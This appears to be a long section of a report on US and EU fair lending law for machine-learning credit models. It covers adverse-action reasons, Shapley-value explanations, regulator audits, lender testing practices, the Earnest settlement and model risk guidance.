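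The CFPB explained how these rules apply to machine learning in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders using complex algorithms must give accurate reasons for a denial, just as other lenders must. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons in the regulation's sample forms if those reasons do not accurately and specifically describe their own. For example, a lender that denied someone because of their shopping habits could not check "insufficient income" just because the form had no closer option.

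The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars, which the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave only general reasons, such as a policy of issuing guidance only where it reduces compliance burdens. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it does not intend to prioritize enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

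The withdrawal did not change the law that the circulars interpreted. NCLC (2025) points out that the statute, the regulation and the official commentary remain in force, and that the CFPB can't easily withdraw the last two because it issued them after public notice and comment. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the 2026 rule that removed the effects test also left the notice requirements in place. The circulars' main conclusions follow from the commentary, which requires accurate reasons and makes no exception for complicated models.

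The withdrawal may matter more for enforcement. A rejected applicant can rarely tell that a stated reason is false, so private lawsuits are a poor substitute for an agency that checks lenders' reasons.

### Reasons from a scorecard

A lender that uses a scorecard can compare the applicant's points for each feature with a benchmark and report the features where the points fell furthest below it. The commentary describes two acceptable benchmarks: the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark, and the average for all applicants.

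Suppose a scorecard assigns points based on card utilization (the share of the card limit in use), length of credit history, and recent inquiries (requests by lenders to see the applicant's credit report). More points mean lower risk, and an applicant needs 105 to pass.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average for approved applicants near the passing mark | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
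|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilization | 20 | 45 | 25 | 28 | 8 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 35 | 10 | 34 | 9 |
| Recent inquiries | 10 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 110 | 55 | 77 | 22 |

Compared with approved applicants, this applicant falls furthest short on utilization and least short on length of history. Compared with all applicants, the largest shortfall is in length of history. If the lender gave only one reason, it would depend on the benchmark, even though the scorecard and the decision are the same.

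Both comparisons are defensible. The first explains why this applicant failed when others narrowly passed. The second identifies what is unusual about the applicant, and low points for inquiries are not unusual here. The first seems more useful to someone who wants to qualify next time, because an applicant with the average score of 77 points would also be denied.

The commentary accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either benchmark. This is a loose standard because the two benchmarks can disagree. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, describes another common practice, comparing the applicant with the best or nearly the best value of each feature. That method tends to pick features with a wide range of points, even if hardly anyone earns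 the maximum.

An accurate list of reasons also doesn't tell applicants how much they need to improve. If this applicant's points for utilization and inquiries rose to the averages for approved applicants, the total would be 100, still 5 points short.

### Shapley values

A boosted-tree model doesn't assign each feature separate points that can be compared, so many lenders and vendors use Shapley values instead. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. In credit, the players are the features, and the gain is the difference in estimated risk between the rejected applicant and a reference applicant whom the lender would approve.

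The version that Nair and colleagues recommend, called Baseline Shapley, starts with the reference applicant's record. It replaces the features one at a time with the rejected applicant's values and notes how much each replacement changes the estimated risk. Because the changes can depend on the order, it averages them over every possible order. For a model with K features, the Shapley value of feature k is

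φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! ] × [ f(S ∪ {k}) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include k, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term f(S) is the model's output for a record that takes the features in S from the rejected applicant and the rest from the reference applicant. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before k. The formula's values for all the features add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants.

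For a scorecard, the order makes no difference, so each Shapley value is the difference in points, as in the table above. When features interact, the results can be less intuitive.

In one example, Shanklin and colleagues measure risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default. A short credit history and high utilization add 4 to an applicant's log-odds, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other features. If the method replaces history first, history adds nothing and utilization adds 4. In the opposite order, utilization adds nothing and history adds 4. The Shapley value averages the two results, so each feature gets 2, and a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries.

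But correcting either the history or the utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the features named in the notice. If the high utilization were an error in the credit report, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that figure.

Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two features is bad, and an applicant has both. Changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would rank as a reason for the denial.

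Shapley values also take a lot of computing. The exact calculation for one reference applicant needs 2^K model outputs for K features, which is more than a million for 20 features. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) puts related features into six groups, which reduces the number to 64. One group contains a card's balance, limit and utilization. Replacing all three together avoids impossible records, such as a $5,000 balance on a $10,000 limit with 20 percent utilization. But the group's result does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, and the lender still has to name a specific reason.

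### How the comparison applicants change the reasons

Sudjianto and Burakov also measured how much the reasons depend on the choice of reference applicants. They simulated credit records so that they would know each applicant's true risk, then trained a boosted-tree model that declined the riskiest 20 percent. In each of five simulations, they compared each of 400 declined applicants with 50 who had narrowly passed. They chose those 50 either at random or for their similarity to the declined applicant in the model's trees.

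Switching from random to similar reference applicants changed the top reason for 32 percent of declined applicants. Removing the trained model's errors, by replacing it with the true risk formula, changed the top reason for only about 7 percent.

The researchers describe one applicant who used 53 percent of a card limit and had an account at least 90 days past due. They chose this case because the change was especially large. The contributions are in log-odds, and positive numbers count against the applicant.

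| | Random reference applicants | Similar reference applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Their average card utilization | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an account 30 or more days past due | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of card debt | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of missed payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |

The top reason for denial is missed payments when the lender uses the random group, but card debt when it uses the similar group, whose members have all missed payments too. Everyone in both groups narrowly passed, so a lender could argue that using either group follows the commentary's first method.

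The random group also makes length of credit history the second reason, although this applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. The simulation deliberately made long histories riskier for people with high utilization. A notice could lawfully say just "length of credit history", and the applicant would probably conclude that 24 years was too short. A lender can prevent such misunderstandings by constraining its model so that a longer history never raises estimated risk. Nair and colleagues used a neural network with constraints of this kind. The drawback is that the model can't use a real pattern that contradicts its constraints.

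A feature can also lower the score a great deal while adding little to the forecast. Among the declined applicants, card debt accounted for an average of 0.42 of the difference from the random reference applicants. But when Sudjianto and Burakov calculated how much card debt added once the rest of the record was known, the average was only 0.19. The two figures use different comparisons, so they need not match, but one reason for the gap is probably that missed payments and inquiries already reflect much of the same financial stress. A lender has to explain the score in the notice, so card debt could still be a principal reason.

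*Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) proposes another method, which compares the applicant with an actual accepted applicant and accounts exactly for the difference between their scores. The advantage is that someone really had the combination of features used for comparison. However, an optimization method might find a smaller change that would have led to approval.

### Tests of whether an explanation is accurate

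In July 2023, FinRegLab and the Stanford researchers Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess published *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, which tested explanation tools on credit models of varying complexity. They checked, among other things, whether the features a tool named for rejected applicants drove the model's predictions. Some tools reliably identified features that did, even in complex models, but no tool did best on every test. FinRegLab published a policy analysis that December, but no federal standard for the tools followed, and the commentary on Regulation B still requires no particular method.

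Researchers measure accuracy in conflicting ways, which is one obstacle to a standard. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight published criteria for "faithfulness", or how accurately an explanation represents a model's behavior. Two of them are easy to apply to a notice. Comprehensiveness is how much the estimated risk falls if the named features change to the reference applicant's values. Sufficiency is how much of the risk remains if only the named features keep the rejected applicant's values.

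The applicant with the interacting features shows how these criteria can conflict. The applicant's log-odds are 9.5 above the reference applicant's.

| Reasons in the notice | Fall in log-odds when the named features change | Log-odds above the reference when only the named features stay |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history and missed payments | 7 | 3 |

The second notice does better on comprehensiveness, because changing the history also removes its joint effect with utilization. The first does better on sufficiency, because a short history adds nothing on its own. The numbers are exact, so better measurement would not resolve the conflict between the two criteria.

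Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria conflict because a bare list of features is ambiguous. It could mean that the denial depended on those features or that they were enough to cause it. They propose choosing a criterion based on the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this approach to the Wells Fargo method and conclude that the reference applicant should be close to the passing mark. Nair and colleagues' illustration instead uses a strong profile, at the favorable 75th percentile of every feature. A reference near the passing mark seems to suit the aim of helping applicants qualify, but it has weaker legal support than Shanklin and colleagues suggest, because the commentary also allows a comparison with all applicants. They leave open whether Shapley values are the right way to rank features that interact.

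### The hidden assumptions in principal reasons

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank features, an applicant might not be able to use the ranking. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) identifies several assumptions that must hold for such explanations to be useful.

One assumption is that changing a feature corresponds to a clear action. An applicant whose notice lists card utilization could pay off some debt or seek a higher limit. Applying for another card might raise the total limit, but it would also add a credit inquiry and could lower the score.

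Another assumption is that the lender can compare changes in different features using only its own data. A year of extra credit history and a $2,000 reduction in card debt might be equally large statistically, but paying off the $2,000 is easy for someone with savings and may take someone without savings more than a year.

Such explanations also leave out how changing a feature would affect the rest of an applicant's life. An applicant who takes a second job to raise their income may have less time to care for a child, which the lender's data doesn't show.

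Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan add that the advice is reliable only if the model stays the same, improving a feature never hurts, and the outcome is a simple yes or no. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant could do everything a notice suggests and still be denied under the new one. The applicant with the 24-year history shows how improving a feature can hurt. And an applicant who crosses the cutoff may be offered a loan that is too expensive to be worth taking.

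Lenders cannot easily fix these problems by tailoring the reasons. To know which changes are realistic for a particular person, a lender would have to learn about that person's family, health and work. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan see a paradox, since explanations meant to respect people's autonomy would require intruding on their lives. Disclosing more features would help, but it would also reveal more of the lender's model. In practice the lender decides which features to disclose. Regulation B limits this power by requiring lenders to state the principal reasons, but they still have much discretion, as the scorecard example shows.

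### What a true reason can leave out

An accurate notice can still omit the information most relevant to discrimination. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, more than half of the risk that the blind model added for a short credit history came from the feature's correlation with group membership. The lender could truthfully give a rejected applicant "length of credit history" as the reason. Nobody could tell from that notice alone whether the feature had served as a proxy, on any definition of the term, because that takes data on many applicants and their groups.

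The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in underwriting, as PYMNTS reported in November 2026. A notice that gave "rental history" as the reason for a denial would be accurate whether or not rental history served as a proxy in that lender's model.

Combinations of features are even harder to recognize. In the earlier example of the former boys' school, the notice would list education and year of graduation, neither of which would suggest sex to most readers.

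The rule's deterrent effect is limited because a lender whose model has found a proxy for race or sex can truthfully name the proxy as its reason. By contrast, a lender that uses race or sex directly has to state a false reason to hide it, which is a second violation. Regulation B's ban on proxies now requires intent, and a list of features offers little evidence of intent. Lenders can also make their explanations misleading.

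### European rulings on credit scores

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. It also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice has applied these rules to credit scores in two rulings.

In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave it a negative score. The bureau told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bureau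 would have made no decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a description of how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

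*SCHUFA* determines who may owe an explanation, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* determines what it must cover. EU law goes further than ECOA on both points. ECOA puts the duty on the lender, even if it bought the score from another company, and Regulation B does not require the lender to say how or why a feature counted. The American rule is broader in that it covers denials by loan officers as well as by models, and requires lenders to send a notice without waiting for a request.

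The kind of explanation the Court suggested also leaves room for choice. The applicant in the scorecard example is 50 points short of the passing mark, and many combinations of changes could make up the difference.

From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct inaccuracies, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). An applicant whose credit report overstated card utilization could then find the error even if the denial notice named only missed payments and inquiries. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's new rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

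## Audits, examinations and enforcement

A regulator can examine the model behind all of a lender's decisions, while a denial notice covers only one decision. But nobody can read through a boosted-tree model with hundreds of features, and lenders often want to keep their models secret. Regulators therefore rely on summaries, test results and the lender's own documents, so what they learn depends on which of these they ask for.

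### A regulator that sees only part of a model

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, describe this problem as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender wants the most accurate forecasts. The regulator wants accurate forecasts too, but it also has another aim, such as smaller gaps between groups. The game has two steps:

1. The regulator chooses a few features and sets the weights that a summary of the lender's model must show for them.
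2. The lender picks the most accurate model whose summary shows those weights.

The summary is a linear regression of the model's predictions on the chosen features. It leaves out all the other features, as well as any curves and interactions. Blattner and colleagues assume that the lender minimizes squared prediction error and can use a model of any form. They also assume that the regulator knows as much as the lender about how the features relate to default. Under these assumptions, the result is simple:

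lender's model = regulator's weights on the summarized features + the rest of the lender's preferred model

Suppose half of all applicants have missed a payment, one in five has never had a credit card, and the two facts are unrelated. The most accurate model adds 10 points to an applicant's predicted risk of default for a missed payment and 10 for never having had a card. Members of a protected group are more likely never to have had a card, so the regulator would prefer a model that adds only 7 points for that. In the table, the regulator's loss is the average squared distance between the lender's model and the regulator's preferred model.

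| Rule | Points for a missed payment | Points for never having had a card | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model that uses only missed payments | 10 | 0 | 0.16 × 7² = 7.84 |
| Any model, with an audit of the weight on missed payments | 10 | 10 | 0.16 × 3² = 1.44 |
| Any model, with an audit of the weight on never having had a card | 10 | 7 | 0 |

The number 0.16 is the variance of a feature that is true for one applicant in five (0.2 × 0.8).

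The simple model gives the regulator full control, because its summary is the whole model. But to stop the lender from adding 3 points too many, the regulator gives up a feature that it wanted to count for 7. Even an audit of the wrong feature does better here. In general, a regulator should allow complex models and audit them if

the part of the disagreement that the summary misses < the part of the regulator's preferred model that a simple model misses

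where both sides are average squared errors. Simple models can therefore be the better choice when the disagreement is large or hard to summarize. If the regulator wanted to add only 4 points for never having had a card, the simple model would cost it 2.56 and the audit of missed payments 5.76. The audit of the disputed feature would still cost it nothing.

Many explanation tools would highlight the wrong feature in this example. They identify the features that account for most of the variation in a model's predictions, and missed payments account for more than the disputed feature does because they divide the applicants more evenly. The regulator would learn that the lender adds 10 points for a missed payment, which the regulator already accepts, but would learn nothing about the disputed weight.

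For a regulator that wants smaller gaps in average scores, Blattner and colleagues work out which features to audit. If the model estimates the chance of repayment, the regulator's preferred estimate is

best estimate − λ / [2π(1 − π)] × (probability of belonging to the majority, given x − π)

where λ is the importance the regulator gives to the gap and π is the majority's share of applicants. The whole adjustment depends on how well an applicant's features predict group membership. A blind model takes in the forbidden attribute through the same kind of probability. The best features to audit are therefore those that best predict group membership, even if they reveal little about default.

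Sometimes the regulator doesn't need to constrain the model. It might care mainly about first-time borrowers while the lender cares about all its applicants equally, but if they agree on each applicant's risk, a flexible model can suit both by being accurate for everyone. A simple model has to give up accuracy for some applicants to gain it for others, so a rule requiring a simple model would make the regulator and the lender disagree about whose risk the model should predict most accurately.

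### Audits of a credit card model

Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 518 features to predict who would default within two years, and measured the results on files they had held back. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses and combined all minorities into one group, about a fifth of the sample. The summaries covered five features. The table shows the majority's advantage over the minority group under a cutoff that approves anyone whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 85 percent.

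| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average estimated repayment (points) | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's model, no constraint | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's model with only five features | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's model with only five features | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
| Lender's model, audited on the features that best explain repayment | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
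| Lender's model, audited on the features that best explain group membership | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

Both audits gave smaller approval gaps and more accurate forecasts than either five-feature model. The audit aimed at group membership almost eliminated the approval gap, while reducing accuracy only slightly more than the other audit did. It examined features such as a person's average card limit and whether they usually paid their balance in full. The other audit relied more on past delinquencies, which predict default well but are less closely tied to group membership. Even the unconstrained model was slightly better than the best five-feature model by the regulator's measure.

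The near-zero approval gap partly reflects the cutoff, since a 4-point gap in average estimates remained. The audits also reduce the lender's forecast accuracy more than it appears from the small differences in the last column. A forecast that gave everyone the average repayment rate would have an error of about 0.130, and the unconstrained model lowers that by about 0.036. Roughly a quarter of this improvement is lost under the audit aimed at group membership, and more than half is lost with the regulator's five-feature model.

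Much of the simple models' extra error comes from limiting them to five features. A linear model with all 518 features had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees. So these results are good evidence against a short list of permitted features but weak evidence against requiring scorecards.

In a second test, the regulator cared only about forecasts in a recession. Blattner and colleagues assumed that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down for a card would all default in bad times and all repay in good times. Either audit lowered the error in bad times from 0.178 to about 0.156, while the regulator's five-feature model had an error of 0.175. The choice of features to audit mattered little, because a history of missed payments helps predict both ordinary defaults and defaults in a recession.

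In the theory, the regulator must build its own preferred model from the lender's data to set the weights, and it must know where it disagrees with the lender in order to aim the audit. The theory also assumes that the lender ignores the gap between groups and does not try to evade the audit, so the part of the model that the regulator can't see contains only useful predictions. A lender that wanted to disadvantage a group could do so through features and interactions outside the summary.

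Regulators could instead wait and fine lenders whose decisions turn out badly. Blattner and colleagues point out that such fines come late and that bad choices are hard to distinguish from bad luck. Lenders that fear punishment for bad luck may also become too cautious.

### How lenders test their own models

US examiners, who do not set model weights, mostly review the testing that a lender has already done. The best account of that work is the interview study that Black and colleagues published in June 2026. They approached more than 100 people and recruited 35 participants from dozens of organizations.

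Lenders usually begin by rating how much fair lending risk a model carries. Models that decide who gets a loan or at what price get the closest review. Staff then ask of each feature whether it is a protected attribute or an obvious proxy for one, whether it has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and how strongly it correlates with a protected attribute. This review produces the red, yellow and green lists of variables.

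Lenders also test their riskiest models for disparate impact, commonly with the adverse impact ratio or the standardized mean difference. One lawyer's institution instead compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considers the model low risk if the two match. This checks calibration within groups and could have caught the errors that Coots and colleagues found at an online lender. But it accepts any disparity in approvals that matches past defaults, and doesn't test whether another model would do better.

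Another lawyer described a lender that often skips statistical tests for models based on ordinary credit data, partly because it isn't sure what it would change. Most tests cover only race and sex. One engineer said lenders have little interest in testing for the other protected attributes because regulators seem satisfied.

When a test shows a problem, most of the lenders look for a less discriminatory model by dropping one feature at a time and retraining. A former regulator said that companies generally go no further. Another participant called the method "old school" and said it no longer works. A few lenders run the much larger searches mentioned earlier, with a tolerance of 1 to 2 percent. One engineer had used a method that trains two competing networks, which had much more effect than dropping features. The former regulator said that several companies accept no loss of performance,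 which rules out nearly every alternative.

### Who decides whether to use a fairer model

At the institutions Black and colleagues studied, the fair lending team usually advises and the business side decides. An executive may conclude that a less discriminatory model isn't worth its cost and keep the original, accepting the legal risk. Executives therefore often treat the law against discrimination as one more expected cost when choosing a model.

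Lenders nearly always decide case by case how much performance an alternative may lose. Fair lending staff tend to accept a small loss for a clear reduction in disparity, while the people responsible for model performance will accept little or none. One participant said that modelers often argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". A difference that small would be far below the random variation between two test samples at almost any lender.

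Two participants complained that a lender may let its model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 percent as conditions change before retraining it, yet refuse the same loss to reduce a disparity. This is a strong argument against claims that tiny losses matter, but a weaker reason to accept the full 5 percent, because the model adopted to reduce the disparity would start at a lower level and also decline over time.

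Many participants blamed the disputes on regulators' failure to set a number, and some wanted one. The lack of a rule gave a few lenders room to try better methods. Others used it to do the minimum and put their effort into documents that would satisfy an examiner. A typical memo describes the model, its variables, its performance and the test results, along with any less discriminatory alternatives the lender found and why it rejected them. An examiner who reads only the memo can check that the lender searched for alternatives, but not how hard it looked.

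### The wall around demographic data

Many lenders keep estimates of applicants' race away from the people who build their models. A separate team holds the estimates, runs the tests and reports the results. This is meant to prevent disparate treatment, since a developer who has never seen the estimates can't easily put race into a model.

At some lenders, the developers can't see the test results either. One engineer told Black and colleagues that developers were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. They had to guess at a change, send the model back and wait for another result. This worked for small scorecards, which a lender could revise quickly, but it wastes a lot of time with large models. One participant said it would take two complete modeling teams to do it properly. Another engineer left a company partly because its fair lending team would hardly talk to the developers.

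One lender gives its developers an automatic bias estimator, which returns basic results on disparities without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits how many times they may use it because, according to the lawyer who described the system, a developer could otherwise run 150 versions of a model and learn the demographic information in a "backhanded" way.

Suppose the estimator uses 400 Black and 600 white test applicants and reports the exact gap between their approval rates. A developer submits two models that make the same decisions, except that the second approves one more person. If that person is Black, the gap narrows by 0.25 points, and if the person is white, it widens by 0.17 points. The developer can therefore tell the person's race, and could learn everyone else's by repeating the test. A more practical approach would be to remove each feature in turn and measure the change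 in the gap. For a model with 150 features, this would take 150 queries and give a rough ranking of how much each feature contributes to the gap.

Rounding the results or adding noise would make both tricks harder, but a cap is easy to enforce. The drawback is that developers need the same feedback to find a less discriminatory model. Searching through thousands of candidates requires measuring the gap thousands of times, and each measurement reveals a little about the hidden attribute. A lender can't let developers learn how to reduce a disparity without also letting them learn something about what causes it.

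Some lenders are moving away from strict separation. Their developers finish the best-performing model and record that they have done so before someone on the same team tests it for disparities. Others use demographic data only to compare finished models, which their lawyers find easier to accept than using it in training. Black and colleagues think lenders often overestimate the legal risk of using better methods. But the revised Regulation B gives lenders more reason for caution than they had when the interviews took place.

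### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

US employment law depends largely on complaints. A worker who suspects discrimination goes to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates and may sue or let the worker sue. Borrowers can sue too, but financial regulators can also inspect lenders routinely, even if no one has complained. Examiners can tell a lender to fix weaknesses in its testing and begin formal enforcement if it doesn't.

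According to Black and colleagues, these examinations were the main reason for lenders' fair lending work. A lawyer at one institution said the institution searched for alternatives more to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than out of concern about lawsuits. Participants also used settlements at other companies to persuade their own executives to do more. One participant who worked with insurers, which do not face the same requirements, had not seen them test regularly for bias.

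This difference is plausible because a rejected borrower can't compare approval rates or find out whether the lender had a fairer model available, while an examiner can request this information before anyone has been harmed. The interviews show that examinations produced tests and documents, some of which existed mainly to satisfy the examiners, but they can't measure how much discrimination the examinations prevented.

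The study also included nobody from smaller financial institutions or state regulators, which limits what it can establish. People who do this work have legal reasons to be discreet and may want to make it look good, although many of the participants' comments were unflattering to their employers. Few other sources exist, because examinations are confidential. Confidentiality may make lenders more candid with examiners, but it prevents outsiders from learning which practices work.

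### The Earnest settlement

State attorneys general can investigate lenders too. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The full agreement, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, sets out the allegations. Earnest denied them and did not admit to breaking any law, and no court ruled on them.

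The main dispute about inputs concerned the Cohort Default Rate, a federal measure of how often a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it to score applications to refinance student loans until September 2017. The state alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalized, in both approvals and loan terms. The rate has an obvious connection to repayment, but it measures other people's defaults, so two applicants with the same income and payment record could get different scores because their colleges had different default rates.

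Earnest's refinancing model began as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand, although the state's announcement described the case as one about artificial intelligence. According to the state, Earnest had no firm procedure for deciding whether a variable would predict default. It then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce decisions on refinancing applications. A model trained this way learns to predict the lender's decisions, including any bias in them.

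Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could also override the refinancing model's recommendations on approvals and prices. They could, for example, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The company had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. The state alleged that applicants with similar finances sometimes got different results.

Until June 2023, Earnest used a separate rule to automatically reject applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, before looking at their ability to repay. Regulation B permits lenders to consider immigration status, but the state argued that automatic denial created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

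Earnest also allegedly gave inadequate notices and did not test its models, or certain of their inputs, for disparate impact. Its policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new underwriting criterion met its fair lending rules, but the officer allegedly never received a certification.

When Earnest employees rejected an application by hand, they chose the reasons for the rejection from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu lacked some of the educational variables that the models used, so employees picked another reason when the right one was missing. Earnest later used software to generate the reasons, but it sometimes produced none. An employee then had to work out why the model had declined the application, but could not see how it had produced that result.

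Under the settlement, Earnest must:

- stop using the Cohort Default Rate and school rank in its models
- end the automatic rejection of people without green cards, and make sure that no model reproduces it
- test its models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee
- keep a list of its models, with their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results
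- record each application's inputs, prediction, decision and price, and the repayment history of each loan it makes
- use interpretable models and check the accuracy of the reasons in every denial notice
- report to the attorney general for several years and provide raw data on request

The record-keeping duty may be the most useful to an outside auditor, who could combine the records with estimates of borrowers' race to run the kind of profit test that Coots and colleagues ran. The state also barred Earnest from asking applicants for access to their social media accounts.

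The bans on inputs are easier to check, but other educational variables that Earnest may still use, such as the type of degree, could partly stand in for the banned ones. The agreement doesn't define "interpretable model". If the state takes the term to mean a model with very few features, the credit card results suggest that the requirement could make the model much less accurate and still leave a disparity.

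Enforcement was also slow. The settlement came nearly eight years after Earnest stopped using the Cohort Default Rate, while an examiner reviewing the model in 2015 could have questioned the variable immediately. The state's claim about that variable relied partly on ECOA's effects test, which the CFPB has since removed from Regulation B, so a similar case today would have to rely more on Massachusetts's own consumer protection law.

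### The federal retreat

Regulators can change what they examine much faster than a legislature can change a statute. Before the CFPB repealed the effects test, it announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue redlining or bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence". Black and colleagues point out that this essentially ended its reviews of potential disparate impact. The agency could make this change without inviting comments or defending a new reading of the law, both of which it later had to do for the repeal.

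The memo still allows a case based on other evidence, such as an email in which an employee describes a plan to exclude a group. When a trained model produces a disparity, statistics are often the only evidence, because the disparity can arise without any employee intending it. Under the memo, examiners can therefore find prejudice among loan officers more easily than a disparity that a model learned from old loans.

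Regulators have also made it harder in general for examiners to criticize banks. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked them to withdraw these policies because of concerns about cyberattacks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The policies could also affect findings about credit models.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (June 2026), citing a Reuters report, said that federal regulators had begun asking banks about their use of AI in routine examinations. A bank can answer such questions well by showing a complete list of models and good controls, even if it has never compared its approval rates by race.

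State examiners may take over some of the work. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and their umbrella organization has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Examiners do not have to use this material.

### Model risk guidance

Banks also check their credit models under a separate set of expectations, known as model risk management. Its purpose is to stop banks from losing money through bad models. On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced the guidance that had governed this work since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), retains the main practices of model validation:

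- reviewing a model's design, assumptions and data
- comparing its predictions with actual outcomes
- monitoring it as borrowers and economic conditions change

The guidance also retains "effective challenge", the principle that independent experts with enough influence to force changes should examine a model critically. Fair lending teams would benefit from that kind of influence, since executives may ignore their advice. But the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a model that predicts default accurately for the bank's portfolio could pass every check while rejecting far more applicants from one group than another.

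The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a violation of law. The guidance recommends that a bank validate any model it buys and monitor the model's results, even if the vendor keeps the code or data secret.

The guidance doesn't cover simple rules without a statistical basis, so it would not have applied to a rule like Earnest's automatic rejection of people without green cards. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because they are new and changing quickly. Banks are supposed to decide for themselves what controls these systems need.

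The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew older guidance on the same day. Its *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the withdrawn documents, among them the OCC's 1997 instructions for examining credit scoring models and their appendix on compliance issues. The three regulators also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

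The OCC (2026) has since published a framework that partly fills the gap by giving examiners a way to ask about systems that the model risk guidance leaves out. It covers banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the current administration's term for AI, including credit decisions and agentic systems. It sorts systems by risk and has sections on compliance, testing, documentation, human control and independent challenge.

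### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union has written the duties for credit models into law. Under its AI Act, companies that develop high-risk credit scoring systems, a class that leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud, must:

- manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life
- examine training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them
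- prepare technical documentation and make the system keep automatic logs
- give users clear instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Banks that use these systems have duties of their own. They must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. They must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. A bank that builds its own scoring model has both sets of duties.

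The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, so no lender has had to comply yet, and there is no evidence on how well the duties work.

The Act requires an assessment before a company puts a credit model on the market or into use, which is earlier than most US enforcement. The developer carries out this assessment itself, but public authorities can check the documents later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As in the United States, how well enforcement works will depend largely on whether authorities examine companies routinely or wait for complaints.

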